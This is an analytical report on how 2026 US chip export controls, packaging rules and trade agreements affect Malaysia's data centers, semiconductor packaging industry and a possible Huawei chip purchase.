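Johari, the trade minister, told data centers on November 18 to comply with the new American rule, AsiaOne reported. Malaysian law didn't require this, so it was a political choice. It was also firmer than his ministry's position during the Skyvast episode in May 2025.

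After the Entity List additions, MITI asked MIDA to notify every data center operator about the seven companies. MITI described the notice as advice, though some coverage, including Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026), made it sound compulsory. But MITI also warned that it would act against anyone who had broken the law. In a statement that Mustaffa quoted, the ministry said Malaysia would not "allow itself to be used as a channel to circumvent export controls."

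MITI counted only two Malaysian companies on the list, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, according to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026). It probably did not count PT Megaspeed International as Malaysian. "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company, so BIS may have listed an Indonesian company under a Malaysian address. The discrepancy has no practical effect on operators, because MIDA's notice covers all seven companies.

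Malaysia has so far given up little by cooperating, since naming seven companies in a notice is easy. Cooperation will get harder in February 2027, when the 90-day period ends and some operators may have to cut off large Chinese customers who pay on time and have broken no Malaysian law.

### Shares, loans and planned data centers

Investors reacted before the rule took effect. On November 17, shares in MN Holdings fell by as much as 19.35% during trading, to 2.71 ringgit, and other Malaysian data center stocks fell sharply, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). MN Holdings builds power connections for data centers and other customers and doesn't rent out chips, so the fall in its shares suggests that investors expected fewer new projects.

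Lenders have become more cautious too. Samuel Tan, who heads the property consultancy Olive Tree, told Mustaffa that money was still in Johor but had become "more selective." He expected funding problems for projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply with the American rules. DayOne got its latest Johor loan in October, before the rule. A similar loan for a project with many Chinese tenants would probably be harder to get or more expensive now.

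It is too early to measure the rule's effect on construction. No company has publicly canceled a Johor project because of it, though one unnamed source has guessed that up to half of Southeast Asia's signed future capacity might never be built. American operators may benefit, because they can bring chips into Malaysia without a license while their local and Singaporean competitors wait for one.

### Will the rule work?

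Supporters say BIS has finally closed an obvious gap, because it made little sense to stop Alibaba from buying Nvidia chips but let it rent thousands of them in Malaysia. John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a way to close "dangerous export control loopholes" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

The rental limit's main strength is that it applies worldwide. A Chinese company that loses its computing in Johor can't replace it by moving to a data center in Japan or Norway. Large AI data centers are also hard to hide, because they need a lot of power and their owners need a steady supply of new chips, spare parts and software. An operator caught cheating could lose that supply.

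Hidden ownership is the most obvious weakness. The rule requires operators to look for indirect Chinese control, but investigators have spent more than two years examining Megaspeed without announcing a conclusion. A data center's sales staff will not do better, and they have a reason not to look closely. Enforcement is also understaffed. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington policy institute, noted in 2025 that BIS had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia.

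Chinese companies could also spread their work over many unconnected data centers, each below the limit. Ten sites with 290 B200s each would provide 2,900 chips. Unconnected sites would be poorly suited to training a large model, and networking them for that purpose would make them count as one data center. But a company could easily use them to answer customers' questions, since each site can run its own copy of the model. The rule would therefore probably restrict training more effectively than everyday use.

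US policy is also less consistent than the rule suggests. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing applications to send Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A Chinese company might get permission to install H200s in Shanghai while a data center in Johor waits for permission to rent it the same chip. This is easier to defend if Washington's aim is to know about and approve each large use than if it is to keep the chips from Chinese companies altogether.

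In the long term, the rule risks helping Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers at the expense of the United States. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are already shifting some of their spending to domestic chips. Those chips are slower and harder to program, so switching will delay the three companies, as the rule's supporters want. It will also give Chinese chipmakers more money and customers with more experience using their chips. The rule will probably reduce Chinese companies' use of American chips in Malaysia over the next year or two, but its effect after that depends on how quickly the Chinese alternatives improve.

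## What does Malaysia's chip packaging industry have at stake?

The November 2026 rule also tightened US control over chip packaging, an industry where Malaysia is much more important globally than it is in AI computing. Buying Huawei chips for a government cloud would not break the packaging rules, and no chip company has publicly said it would leave Malaysia over such a purchase. The more serious danger is that the US could retaliate by imposing tariffs or delaying approvals, but this is a guess, and US officials have not threatened to do either.

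### From wafer to finished chip

A chip factory makes many copies of a chip at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. The copies, called dies, are fragile and can't yet be connected to a circuit board. Packaging and testing turn them into usable parts:

1. Machines touch each die with tiny probes to find out which ones work.
2. A saw or laser cuts the wafer into separate dies.
3. Machines attach each good die to a base and connect the two with fine wires or small bumps of solder.
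4. The packager seals the die in plastic or under a metal lid.
5. The finished chip goes through tests at different speeds and temperatures, and the packager sorts it by quality.

Advanced packaging puts several dies in one package, with far more connections between them than a circuit board could provide. AI accelerators need it for two reasons. Chip-printing machines can expose only about 8.6 square centimeters at a time, so designers who want a larger processor have to join dies together, as Huawei did with the 910C and Nvidia with the B200. Accelerators also have to read huge amounts of data from memory, so packagers place stacks of memory right beside the processor and connect them with thousands of very short wires.

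TSMC, in Taiwan, does most of this work for Nvidia's accelerators. Malaysian plants mainly package PC processors, memory, radio chips for phones, and simpler chips that control cars and industrial machines.

### One chip's route through Penang

Intel might make the wafer for a laptop processor at its factory in Ireland. It then flies the wafer to Kulim, an industrial town on the Malaysian mainland near Penang, where a plant tests the dies and cuts them apart. The dies that pass go to Intel's plants in Penang for assembly and final testing. Intel then ships the processor to a laptop maker, perhaps in China or Vietnam, and the laptop may be sold in the United States.

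Intel owns the chip throughout this journey. A smaller chip designer would hire a contract packager, called an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) company. The designer would still own the die, and the packager would charge only for the package and the test (Sean, 2026, *OSAT, Explained*).

Export figures therefore overstate what Malaysia earns from packaging chips. If, hypothetically, dies worth $100 arrive in Penang and leave as finished chips worth $115, Malaysia records $115 of exports but has added only $15 of value. The same gap exists for any country that finishes expensive goods made elsewhere.

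### How large is the industry?

Officials and journalists often write that Malaysia has 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing. Newspapers were using the figure by 2021 to explain why Covid closures in Malaysia were causing chip shortages abroad. They usually attributed it to Malaysian officials or the industry's trade association, without giving a base year or saying whether it measured revenue, output or capacity. The government was still using the figure when it launched its semiconductor strategy in 2024. It is best read as a rough estimate of Malaysia's share around 2020, and it may be too high or too low for 2026.

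Malaysia exported about 601 billion ringgit of electrical and electronic goods in 2024, roughly 40% of all its exports. Chips are the largest part of that category, which also includes computers and solar panels.

On December 6, 2026, Anwar said the chip industry involved tens of billions of ringgit and that US restrictions could affect tens of thousands of Malaysian jobs, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). His ringgit figure is far below the export total, but he may have meant investment or the value added in Malaysia, both of which would be smaller.

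Foreign investment grew quickly as companies looked for sites outside China. The Financial Times reported that Penang attracted $12.8 billion in 2023, more than it had received from 2013 to 2020 combined. Intel announced a $7 billion expansion in 2021, including an advanced packaging plant in Penang. In December 2025 Anwar said the plant was almost finished and that Intel would invest another 860 million ringgit.

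### Who owns the plants?

Intel opened its first factory outside the United States in Penang in 1972, and by 2023 it had about 15,000 employees in Malaysia. Other American companies followed, though not all of them went to the north, where Penang is. The table lists some of the main companies.

| Company | Owners | Malaysian sites | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | American | Penang, Kulim | Packaging and testing processors |
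| Micron | American | Penang, Muar | Packaging and testing memory |
| Texas Instruments | American | Kuala Lumpur, Melaka | Packaging and testing simpler chips |
| TF AMD | 85% Chinese, 15% American | Penang | Packaging AMD's processors |
| Infineon | German | Kulim, Melaka | Making and packaging power chips |
| Inari Amertron | Malaysian | Penang | Packaging radio chips, mostly for Broadcom |
| Unisem | Malaysian and Chinese | Ipoh | Contract packaging |
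| SilTerra | 60% Malaysian, 40% Chinese | Kulim | Making older types of chip |

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, sold 85% of its Penang plant in 2016 to a Chinese packager now called Tongfu Microelectronics. AMD and the plant depend on each other as customer and supplier. Another Chinese packager, Tianshui Huatian, became Unisem's largest shareholder in 2019. A Beijing investment fund owns the Chinese share of SilTerra.

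Malaysian-owned packagers depend on American customers too. Inari's sales come mostly from Broadcom, an American company that designs radio chips for smartphones. Inari would lose most of its business if Broadcom moved its orders elsewhere, even if the foreign-owned plants in Penang stayed open.

Chinese customers have also become more important. Reuters reported in December 2023 that Chinese designers were asking Malaysian companies to package some of their most advanced chips, including graphics processors, in case Washington widened its sanctions. The report relied on unnamed sources, who said some companies had already signed contracts. But Unisem's chairman, John Chia, said on the record that many Chinese chip designers had come to Malaysia for a second source of supply because of sanctions. At the time, US rules allowed this work as long as the Malaysian company only assembled the chips.

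Malaysian plants buy some of their materials from China, such as metal frames, plastics and circuit-board bases. They have more choice of machines, because leading suppliers of cutting, bonding and testing equipment are in Japan, Singapore, Europe and the United States. China's control of rare earths and some other raw materials could affect both these suppliers and the Malaysian plants.

### The plan to move beyond packaging

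Packagers earn much less from a successful chip than designers do. The government tried to move Malaysia into higher-earning work with the National Semiconductor Strategy, which Anwar launched in May 2024. The government promised 25 billion ringgit in public support over about 10 years, more than 12 times the budget of the sovereign AI project, and aimed to attract 500 billion ringgit in investment. It also set targets of 60,000 trained engineers and at least 10 Malaysian companies in chip design and advanced packaging, each with annual revenue of at least 1 billion ringgit.

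At the launch, Anwar offered Malaysia as the "most neutral and non-aligned location" for chip production. He was pitching to both American companies, which could use Malaysia to reduce their dependence on China, and Chinese companies, which could use it to reduce their exposure to the United States.

In March 2025 the government agreed to pay Arm, a British chip-design company owned mostly by Japan's SoftBank, $250 million over 10 years. Arm licenses designs to most of its customers, who adapt them and combine them with their own. Malaysia was to receive several designs for local companies, along with training for 10,000 engineers, a sixth of the strategy's target. The government hoped that Malaysian companies would be selling their own AI chips within five to 10 years.

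One early result came in August 2025, when SkyeChip, a Penang company, presented a small AI processor designed to run inside devices instead of in data centers. Malaysia already had experienced chip engineers, many of them trained by Intel and other foreign companies, so a local design industry is a realistic aim. But SkyeChip's processor is far from competing with Nvidia's, and most of what the government can point to by 2026 is spending, training and new factories. It is too early to expect 10 large Malaysian design companies.

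### Why Washington worries about packagers

A packager can combine chips that look harmless into a restricted one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes a customer who orders dies just small enough to avoid suspicion, then hires a packager to build them into a more powerful product. The factory that made the dies might never find out how they were used.

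The number of transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations, gives a rough idea of its power. Nvidia's A100, which is just powerful enough to fall into the most tightly controlled category, has about 54 billion. A designer could order dies with 28 billion each and have two packaged together, for a total of 56 billion, slightly more than the A100.

Since January 2025, BIS has therefore presumed that certain processors are restricted AI chips unless someone shows otherwise. The presumption covers logic chips, which do calculations instead of storing data, made at "16/14 nanometers" or with a more advanced process. This label refers to a generation of technology and no longer measures a particular part of the chip. Factories have sold chips of this generation since about 2015, so the presumption can cover an ordinary phone processor as well as an AI accelerator.

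BIS chose these tests because companies can check them. A factory knows which process it used, and it can work out the transistor count with the packager. Neither has to rely on what the designer says about the chip's speed.

### What changed in November 2026

Under the 2025 rule, an exporter could overcome the presumption if the chip's designer was on BIS's approved list or met the conditions for an "authorized" designer. The designer also had to attest that the chip was below the performance limit, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025). For other designers, either the factory or a BIS-approved packager could package the chip and confirm that it had a low transistor count.

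The new rule removes those last two options for designers in certain countries. The fullest account is *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the Korean trade newspaper ETNews. It gives the basic limit as 30 billion transistors and counts 24 approved packagers worldwide, six of them Korean. According to the article, the change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese factories in pieces small enough to pass the test.

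| Who designed the chip? | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorized designer | No license if the designer attests to low performance | Same |
| Another designer in a country outside the new limits | No license if the factory or an approved packager confirms a low transistor count | Same |
| Another designer in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | No license if the factory or an approved packager confirms a low transistor count | License |
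| Another designer in China or another country of concern | No license if the factory or an approved packager confirms a low transistor count | License |

The table covers only this presumption, and other US controls may still require a license. The new limits depend on where the designer's ultimate parent is based as well as where the designer is, so they would apply to a design company in Germany with a Malaysian or Chinese parent.

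The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its rule that the change gives Washington "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries. In practice, a Malaysian designer now needs American approval to sell even a modest processor made with a modern process. This requirement applies wherever the chip is packaged, so the designer can't avoid it by moving the work from Penang to Korea.

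### What must a Malaysian packager do?

A packager that works only on older chips, memory or simple power chips can mostly ignore the presumption. One that handles modern processors has to answer several questions before shipping them:

1. Did the factory use a 16/14-nanometer process or a more advanced one? If not, the presumption doesn't apply.
2. Who designed the chip, where is that company, and where is its ultimate parent?
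3. Has BIS approved the designer, or does the designer meet the conditions for authorized status? If so, the packager needs the designer's statement about the chip's performance.
4. If not, is the designer outside the countries covered by the new limits? An approved packager can then confirm the number of transistors in the finished package. A packager that BIS has not approved can't use this option.
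5. If none of these options works, does anyone have a license for the shipment?

The answer to the third question needs regular checking. Authorized designers have to give the factory information about themselves and their customers, which the factory passes to BIS, according to the American law firm Wilson Sonsini. Their status is also temporary. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the deadline for authorized designers to apply for full approval from April to December 31, 2026. A designer loses its authorized status 180 days after applying, according to another law firm, ArentFox Schiff. If a designer applies on the last day and BIS has not approved it by the end of June 2027, a packager could then lose the right to ship that designer's chips without a license.

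Authorized status probably won't help Malaysian designers. BIS created it in 2025 for companies headquartered in Taiwan or a group of close US partners that excludes Malaysia. A Malaysian designer would need to get onto the approved list or apply for licenses.

The new rule hurts Malaysia's plans for chip design more than its existing packaging business. Intel, AMD and Broadcom are already approved designers, so their products can keep moving through Penang. But a start-up that uses Arm's designs to make a modern processor would have to deal with BIS before its first sale. A large company can hire export lawyers for this, but a start-up may run out of money while it waits.

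Malaysian packagers could also lose the Chinese business that grew after 2023. A Chinese designer that came to Malaysia to package a modern processor now needs a license unless it has BIS approval, which it is unlikely to get. No one has published an estimate of how much of Malaysia's packaging revenue comes from these chips. The share is probably small because most Malaysian plants work on chips that the presumption doesn't cover or for designers that BIS has approved.

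Companies seem unsure about the details of the US chip restrictions. Trade minister Johari said on November 18 that Malaysia was asking Washington to clarify its licensing requirements, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The next day, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for more guidance and support for companies. By December 6, Anwar had told Johari and the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, to find out how the restrictions were affecting the chip industry, according to CNA's *Malaysia PM Anwar chooses ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). The rule had been in effect for about two and a half weeks by then. Anwar called the matter worrying but under control for now, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions*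 (2026).

### Would buying Huawei chips put packagers at legal risk?

BIS's May 2025 warning does not apply to most packaging companies. It applies to those who deal in Ascend chips, such as TM, its suppliers and anyone who services the machines. A packager in Penang that handles Intel processors or Broadcom radio chips is not involved with Ascend chips, and being in the same country does not make it responsible for a government purchase.

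The packaging rule wouldn't apply to the purchase either, because Malaysia would buy the 910C as a finished product in a Huawei server. But if Huawei asked a Malaysian company to package Ascend chips or assemble the servers locally, that company would be handling the chips itself and could lose access to American equipment and customers. No report on the sovereign AI project has mentioned such a plan.

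### Would American customers leave?

There is no public evidence that any chip company has considered moving out of Malaysia because of the Huawei reports. Companies choose packaging sites for their costs, engineers, suppliers, taxes and tariffs. Intel and Texas Instruments have packaging plants in Chengdu, China, where state bodies widely use Huawei equipment. A few hundred or even several thousand Huawei chips in a Malaysian government data center seem unlikely to bother them more.

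Malaysian plants would also be hard to replace quickly, and a shortage of a simple part that costs a few dollars can stop production of a vehicle that sells for tens of thousands. When Covid outbreaks closed factories in Malaysia in 2021, Ford stopped building its F-150 pickup truck in Kansas City for a week and blamed a shortage of chip-related parts from Malaysia.

To move production, a packager has to buy new machines, train engineers and find local suppliers. A carmaker may then need months to test chips from the new line before it trusts them in brakes or engines. Amkor, a large American packager, is building a $7 billion complex in Arizona but doesn't expect to start production there until 2028. Vietnam and the Philippines have packaging plants, but neither could absorb Malaysia's work in a few months.

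A slow departure is more plausible than a sudden one. Intel would not abandon a new Penang plant, but it or another company could put its next one in Vietnam, Arizona or India. Malaysia might not notice the loss for years, and it would be hard to prove that Huawei was a factor. US tariffs on chips would probably affect these decisions much more than the hardware in a government cloud.

### Could Washington retaliate against the industry?

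The US government could hurt Malaysian packagers by putting tariffs on chips from Malaysia, refusing to approve Malaysian designers, or delaying licenses. The import restrictions threatened in the November rule would apply only to countries that tolerate evasion.

Malaysian leaders seem to consider the industry when they deal with Washington. On December 1, Anwar accepted the new rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from other countries. He also said that Malaysia had to consider the American companies investing in its chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was talking about the data center restrictions, not the Huawei purchase, but if packaging affects his response to one American demand, it probably affects his response to others.

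Retaliation would also be expensive for the United States. A tariff on Malaysian chips would fall on Intel, Micron and Texas Instruments, and on the American companies that buy from them. Slowing approvals for Malaysian chip designers would be easier for Washington, because it would do less harm to American companies and attract less attention. It would also hurt chip design, the part of the industry that Malaysia most wants to build.

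## What do Malaysia's trade ties with the United States put at risk?

Malaysia's exports to the United States in 2024 were worth almost 100 times the budget of the sovereign AI project, so even a small tariff increase could cost more than the project. The trade agreement the two countries signed in October 2025 contains promises that would be hard to reconcile with buying Huawei chips, but the agreement is not in force. The more immediate danger is a US proposal from November 2026 for an 18% tariff on Malaysian goods, which could rise to 25% if talks go badly.

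### Trade and investment

Malaysia's trade with the United States came to 325 billion ringgit in 2024, according to MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). Malaysia exported 198.65 billion ringgit of goods and imported about 126 billion. Its exports to the United States reached 166.38 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2025, a monthly rate about 12% above the 2024 average. Two-way trade rose 10.1% in the first four months of 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026).

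Semiconductors accounted for 56.2 billion ringgit, or 28%, of Malaysia's 2024 exports to the United States. Adding computers, computer parts and other electronics brings the share to more than half. These figures include the value of chip dies made in other countries.

Excluding semiconductors, which can face a separate tariff, Malaysia's 2024 exports to the United States were worth about 142 billion ringgit. Raising the tariff on those goods by 1.4 percentage points would add about 2 billion ringgit a year in duties, as much as Malaysia's whole sovereign AI budget. American importers pay the tariff to US customs, but they may demand lower prices from Malaysian suppliers or buy from another country.

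Malaysia also approved roughly 60 billion ringgit of American investment in the first nine months of 2026, about a sixth of all the investment it approved. Higher tariffs would make Malaysia a worse place to build a factory that sells to Americans. They would matter much less to an American cloud company building a data center, because a data center doesn't ship goods to the United States.

### What each side promised

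Trump and Anwar signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on October 26, 2025. The United States mainly promised to keep its general tariff on Malaysian goods at 19%. It had threatened 25% in July, then settled on 19% as part of a deal that included large Malaysian purchases, according to The Star's *Malaysia agrees to boost tech, LNG purchases from U.S* (2025).

The United States also agreed to exempt 1,711 types of product, including palm oil, rubber and aircraft parts. Vietnam's Ministry of Industry and Trade's *US reach agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia on reciprocal trade* (2025) values these exports at about $5.2 billion, or about 12% of what Malaysia sold to the United States in 2024.

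In return, Malaysia offered to cut or remove import duties on 98.4% of its tariff categories, as The Sun reported. Some of the cuts would take up to nine years, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *The US–Malaysia Agreement* (2025), an analysis by an American trade law firm. Malaysia also promised to help arrange about $70 billion of investment in the United States over 10 years. The annex published by the World Trade Institute (2025) lists planned purchases, including:

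- **Aircraft:** 30 Boeing planes, with an option for 30 more.
- **Natural gas:** about $2 billion a year, which could rise to $3.4 billion.
- **Technology:** $150 billion of semiconductors, aerospace parts and data center equipment from American companies between 2025 and 2029.
- **Telecommunications:** $119 million of American products and services for TM.

The technology target comes to $30 billion a year, more than everything Malaysia imported from the United States in 2024. The annex counts purchases from American companies, so Nvidia chips made in Taiwan might qualify. But Article 6.3 refers to goods that originate in the United States, which would exclude them. The article also says only that Malaysia "intends" to make or help arrange the purchases, so missing a target would not clearly break the agreement.

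TM could meet its $119 million target by buying Nvidia systems for the sovereign AI project. It could also meet the target with other American products and still buy Huawei's chips.

The digital provisions mostly protect American companies. Malaysia may not impose digital taxes that discriminate against them (Article 3.1) or make them hand over technology as a condition of doing business (Article 3.4). It must consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement that would jeopardize essential US interests (Article 3.3).

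Malaysia has a good case for keeping American cloud companies away from classified files, even though Article 3.2 forbids discrimination against American digital services. A footnote preserves Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest, and Article 7.1 recognizes each country's existing right to protect its essential security. Article 3.2 also requires Malaysia to allow data transfers abroad, but only for business, so that requirement doesn't cover intelligence files.

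### Would buying Huawei chips breach the agreement?

The main text of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), published by the American Presidency Project, never mentions Huawei or China. However, *Trump Administration strikes trade agreements with four Southeast Asian countries*, a legal analysis on JD Supra, describes China as the likely target of the security commitments. The table paraphrases the provisions most relevant to a Huawei purchase.

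| Provision | What Malaysia promises | Would a Huawei purchase conflict with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5.1 | To match US import restrictions on other countries, or agree on a timeline, to address a shared concern | Not unless Washington notifies Malaysia of a relevant restriction |
| Article 5.2(1) | To align with US export controls and stop its companies from undermining them | Possibly, because of the BIS warning |
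| Article 5.2(2) | To cooperate toward restricting dealings with companies on US blacklists | It would conflict with the aim, but the duty is weak |
| Article 6.2 | To ensure that state-controlled companies buy on commercial grounds and don't discriminate against US goods | It depends on the price and TM's reasons |
| Annex III | To use only communications suppliers that don't compromise security | Doubtful for AI accelerators |

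Under Article 5.2(1), Malaysia must align with "all unilateral export controls in force by the United States." BIS has warned that using the 910C could violate one of those controls, General Prohibition 10. Washington could argue that Malaysia is failing to align with American controls if it lets its national telecom company buy the chip.

Malaysia could reply that the article is about stopping sensitive technology from reaching the wrong buyers. To "backfill" a control normally means selling a restricted customer what American companies no longer can, whereas TM would be buying. This narrower reading is supported by The Sun's account of the negotiations, which says the security section deals with exports of AI chips from the United States, but the word "all" in the article favors Washington's broader one.

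Article 5.2(2) is the most awkward for Malaysia because it refers to the Entity List, which includes Huawei. The list mainly restricts sales to Huawei, but Malaysia's promise covers "transactions," which would include buying from Huawei. However, Malaysia promised only to cooperate "with a view to restricting" these transactions, in line with its own laws, so the article does not ban them.

Malaysia has been selective about the list in practice, warning data centers about seven blacklisted companies but signing a cyber security memorandum with Huawei.

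Article 6.2 would matter if TM counts as state-controlled, a term the agreement's main text does not define. If TM paid more for slower chips because the government preferred Huawei, American officials could say TM had ignored commercial considerations. A large discount from Huawei would help Malaysia's case. The agreement gives the government a reason to call the decision "purely commercial," as one of Bloomberg's sources did, though there is no evidence that the source had Article 6.2 in mind.

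The supplier clause in Annex III covers infrastructure such as 5G networks, satellites and undersea cables. An AI accelerator is not clearly communications technology, even in a telecom company's data center. Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching told parliament in November 2025 that Malaysia only had to consult the United States about suppliers and that the United States had no veto, according to Bernama's *ART Agreement* (2025).

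The agreement provides no court or independent panel to settle these disputes. Under Article 7.4, a country that believes the other has broken a promise can act under its own law, after seeking consultations "when practicable." The United States would therefore not have to persuade a neutral judge that a Huawei purchase was a breach. Either country can also leave the agreement with 180 days' notice.

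### Is the agreement in force?

The agreement takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date. Malaysia had not ratified it by June 2026. In July, trade minister Johari said the government would assess it and consult members of parliament before deciding, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). Neither government has announced ratification since then.

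*The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, a fact sheet from the Office of the US Trade Representative, calls the agreement "legally binding," but its obligations can't bind Malaysia until it takes effect. A country that has signed a treaty is generally expected not to defeat the treaty's purpose before ratifying it, but buying one set of chips would hardly do that.

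The bargain changed on February 20, 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. Trump had used that 1977 law to impose the 19% tariff. He replaced it with a temporary tariff under a different law, which allows tariffs for up to 150 days without approval from Congress.

The temporary tariff expired on July 24. That day, the United States began charging tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on goods from 60 economies over forced labor, Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026) reported. The United States imposed them under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices.

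| Period | General US tariff on Malaysian goods | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to February 2026 | 19% | Emergency powers |
| February to July 2026 | 10% | Temporary tariff |
| Since July 24, 2026 | 10% | Section 301, forced labor |
| Proposed in November 2026 | Up to 18%, or up to 25% if talks fail | Section 301, excess capacity |

These tariffs come on top of ordinary customs duties, and some goods have exemptions or separate rates.

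Malaysia had made extensive commitments to keep its tariff at 19%, but after the ruling it paid 10% without ratifying anything. The ruling also weakened Article 5.3, which lets the United States end its agreement with Malaysia and restore the original 24% tariff if Malaysia signs a trade agreement with another country that endangers essential US interests. That rate came from an emergency order, so Washington would now need another law to impose it.

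Yusof (2026) reported in *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* that the lower tariff depends on labor reforms Malaysia has promised. Article 2.9 of the unratified agreement contains a similar commitment, which requires Malaysia to ban imports made with forced labor.

### The November tariff proposal

On November 25, 2026, USTR (2026) found that 14 economies, including Malaysia, China, the European Union and Japan, had unfair policies that led to excess manufacturing capacity and hurt American commerce. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer accused many trading partners of holding down wages and subsidizing industry, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026).

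The United States proposed a tariff of up to 18% for Malaysia. That includes the existing 10%, so the increase would be at most eight percentage points. Washington would consider up to 25% on all products if it found Malaysia's consultations and commitments unsatisfactory, according to *馬來西亞關稅提案最高18%，部長要守住19%上限* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. Johari wants to keep the total at or below 19% and expects talks to continue into the first quarter of 2027.

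MITI denied that Malaysia has excess capacity that distorts world markets, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia rejects U.S. excess-capacity claims* (2026). None of the new tariffs are in effect. Written comments and requests to speak at the hearings are due by January 5, 2027, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). USTR has not said when it will decide.

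The proposal would almost restore the 19% tariff that the court struck down. It could also let Washington press Malaysia to keep promises from an agreement that isn't in force, if those promises count among the "commitments" Washington judges. On Malaysia's 2024 exports to the United States, excluding semiconductors, a 25% tariff would add about 10 billion ringgit a year in duties compared with an 18% tariff, or five times the sovereign AI budget.

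### The separate tariff on semiconductors

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department must investigate first, but the law sets no maximum tariff. The Supreme Court's ruling on emergency powers did not affect Section 232.

In January 2026, Trump used Section 232 to put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI308, and on some products that contain them. He exempted imports for uses such as US data centers, research and start-ups. The tariff covers little of what Malaysia's packaging plants produce, but Trump said that broader semiconductor tariffs might follow.

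A broad tariff would be much more serious for Malaysia. US customs generally treats a chip as coming from the country where it was assembled, so a processor packaged in Penang can count as Malaysian even if its die came from an American factory. If packaging raised a chip's value from $100 to $115, a 25% tariff on the finished chip would be about $29, almost twice the $15 that packaging added. The chip's owner would have a strong reason to package it in a country with a lower tariff.

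MITI cited the risk of high chip tariffs as one reason to sign the agreement. But the agreement doesn't limit Section 232 tariffs, as Cassidy Levy Kent pointed out. In the joint statement on MITI's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)* page, the United States said only that it "may positively consider" the agreement when it acts under Section 232. The European Union got a firmer promise in 2025 that semiconductor tariffs would not exceed 15%.

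A Huawei purchase could make American officials less willing to grant Malaysia an exemption. They never promised one, so they could refuse without showing that Malaysia had broken any rule.

### The argument over sovereignty

Malaysian critics objected most strongly to Article 5.1. Azmin Ali, a former trade minister now in the opposition, called it the "most damaging clause" and said it would force Malaysia to side with Washington, according to The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*. Azmin argued that if the United States blocked imports from China, Malaysia would have to do the same. China has also objected to the agreement.

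Another critic, the member of parliament Wee Ka Siong, compared Malaysia's agreement with the one Cambodia signed the same day. He said Cambodia's commitments applied only if they did not affect its sovereignty, while Malaysia had no such protection. Yin (2025), in *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II*, warned that Malaysia's agreement could leave it less room to run its own industrial policy. That warning came from the Khazanah Research Institute, which Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund sponsors, so criticism was not limited to the opposition.

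Zafrul Aziz, then trade minister, replied that the agreement had "guardrails." According to MITI, Article 5.1 applies only when the two countries share an economic or security concern, and they must discuss it before Malaysia acts. The ministry added that Malaysia would follow its own laws. It also stressed that Malaysia had not needed to change any law before signing (The Vibes, 2025).

The text partly supports the government's position. Article 5.1 refers to a "shared" concern, and Malaysia could refuse to act by denying that it shares one. But the article doesn't specify who decides whether a concern is shared. After Washington notifies it of a restriction, Malaysia "shall" adopt an equivalent measure or agree on a timeline for one, and it has no explicit right to refuse.

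MITI's defense of Article 5.2 is weaker. The ministry wrote that the article "merely" provides for cooperation under Malaysian law, but it left out the article's promise to align with all US export controls. Malaysian law determines how the government would carry out that promise, and the article has no "shared concern" condition. Malaysia could sign the agreement without changing its laws, but that is weak evidence for the ministry's defense because the agreement would require new measures later.

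The agreement would therefore limit Malaysia's choices if it took effect, as critics say. Washington still couldn't dictate each decision, because many of the duties are vague and Malaysia could leave. The main constraint would be what Malaysia would lose by leaving.

### How credible is trade retaliation?

US officials have not publicly threatened tariffs over the Huawei chips. When the State Department warned about "untrusted suppliers" in September 2026, it did not mention a trade penalty.

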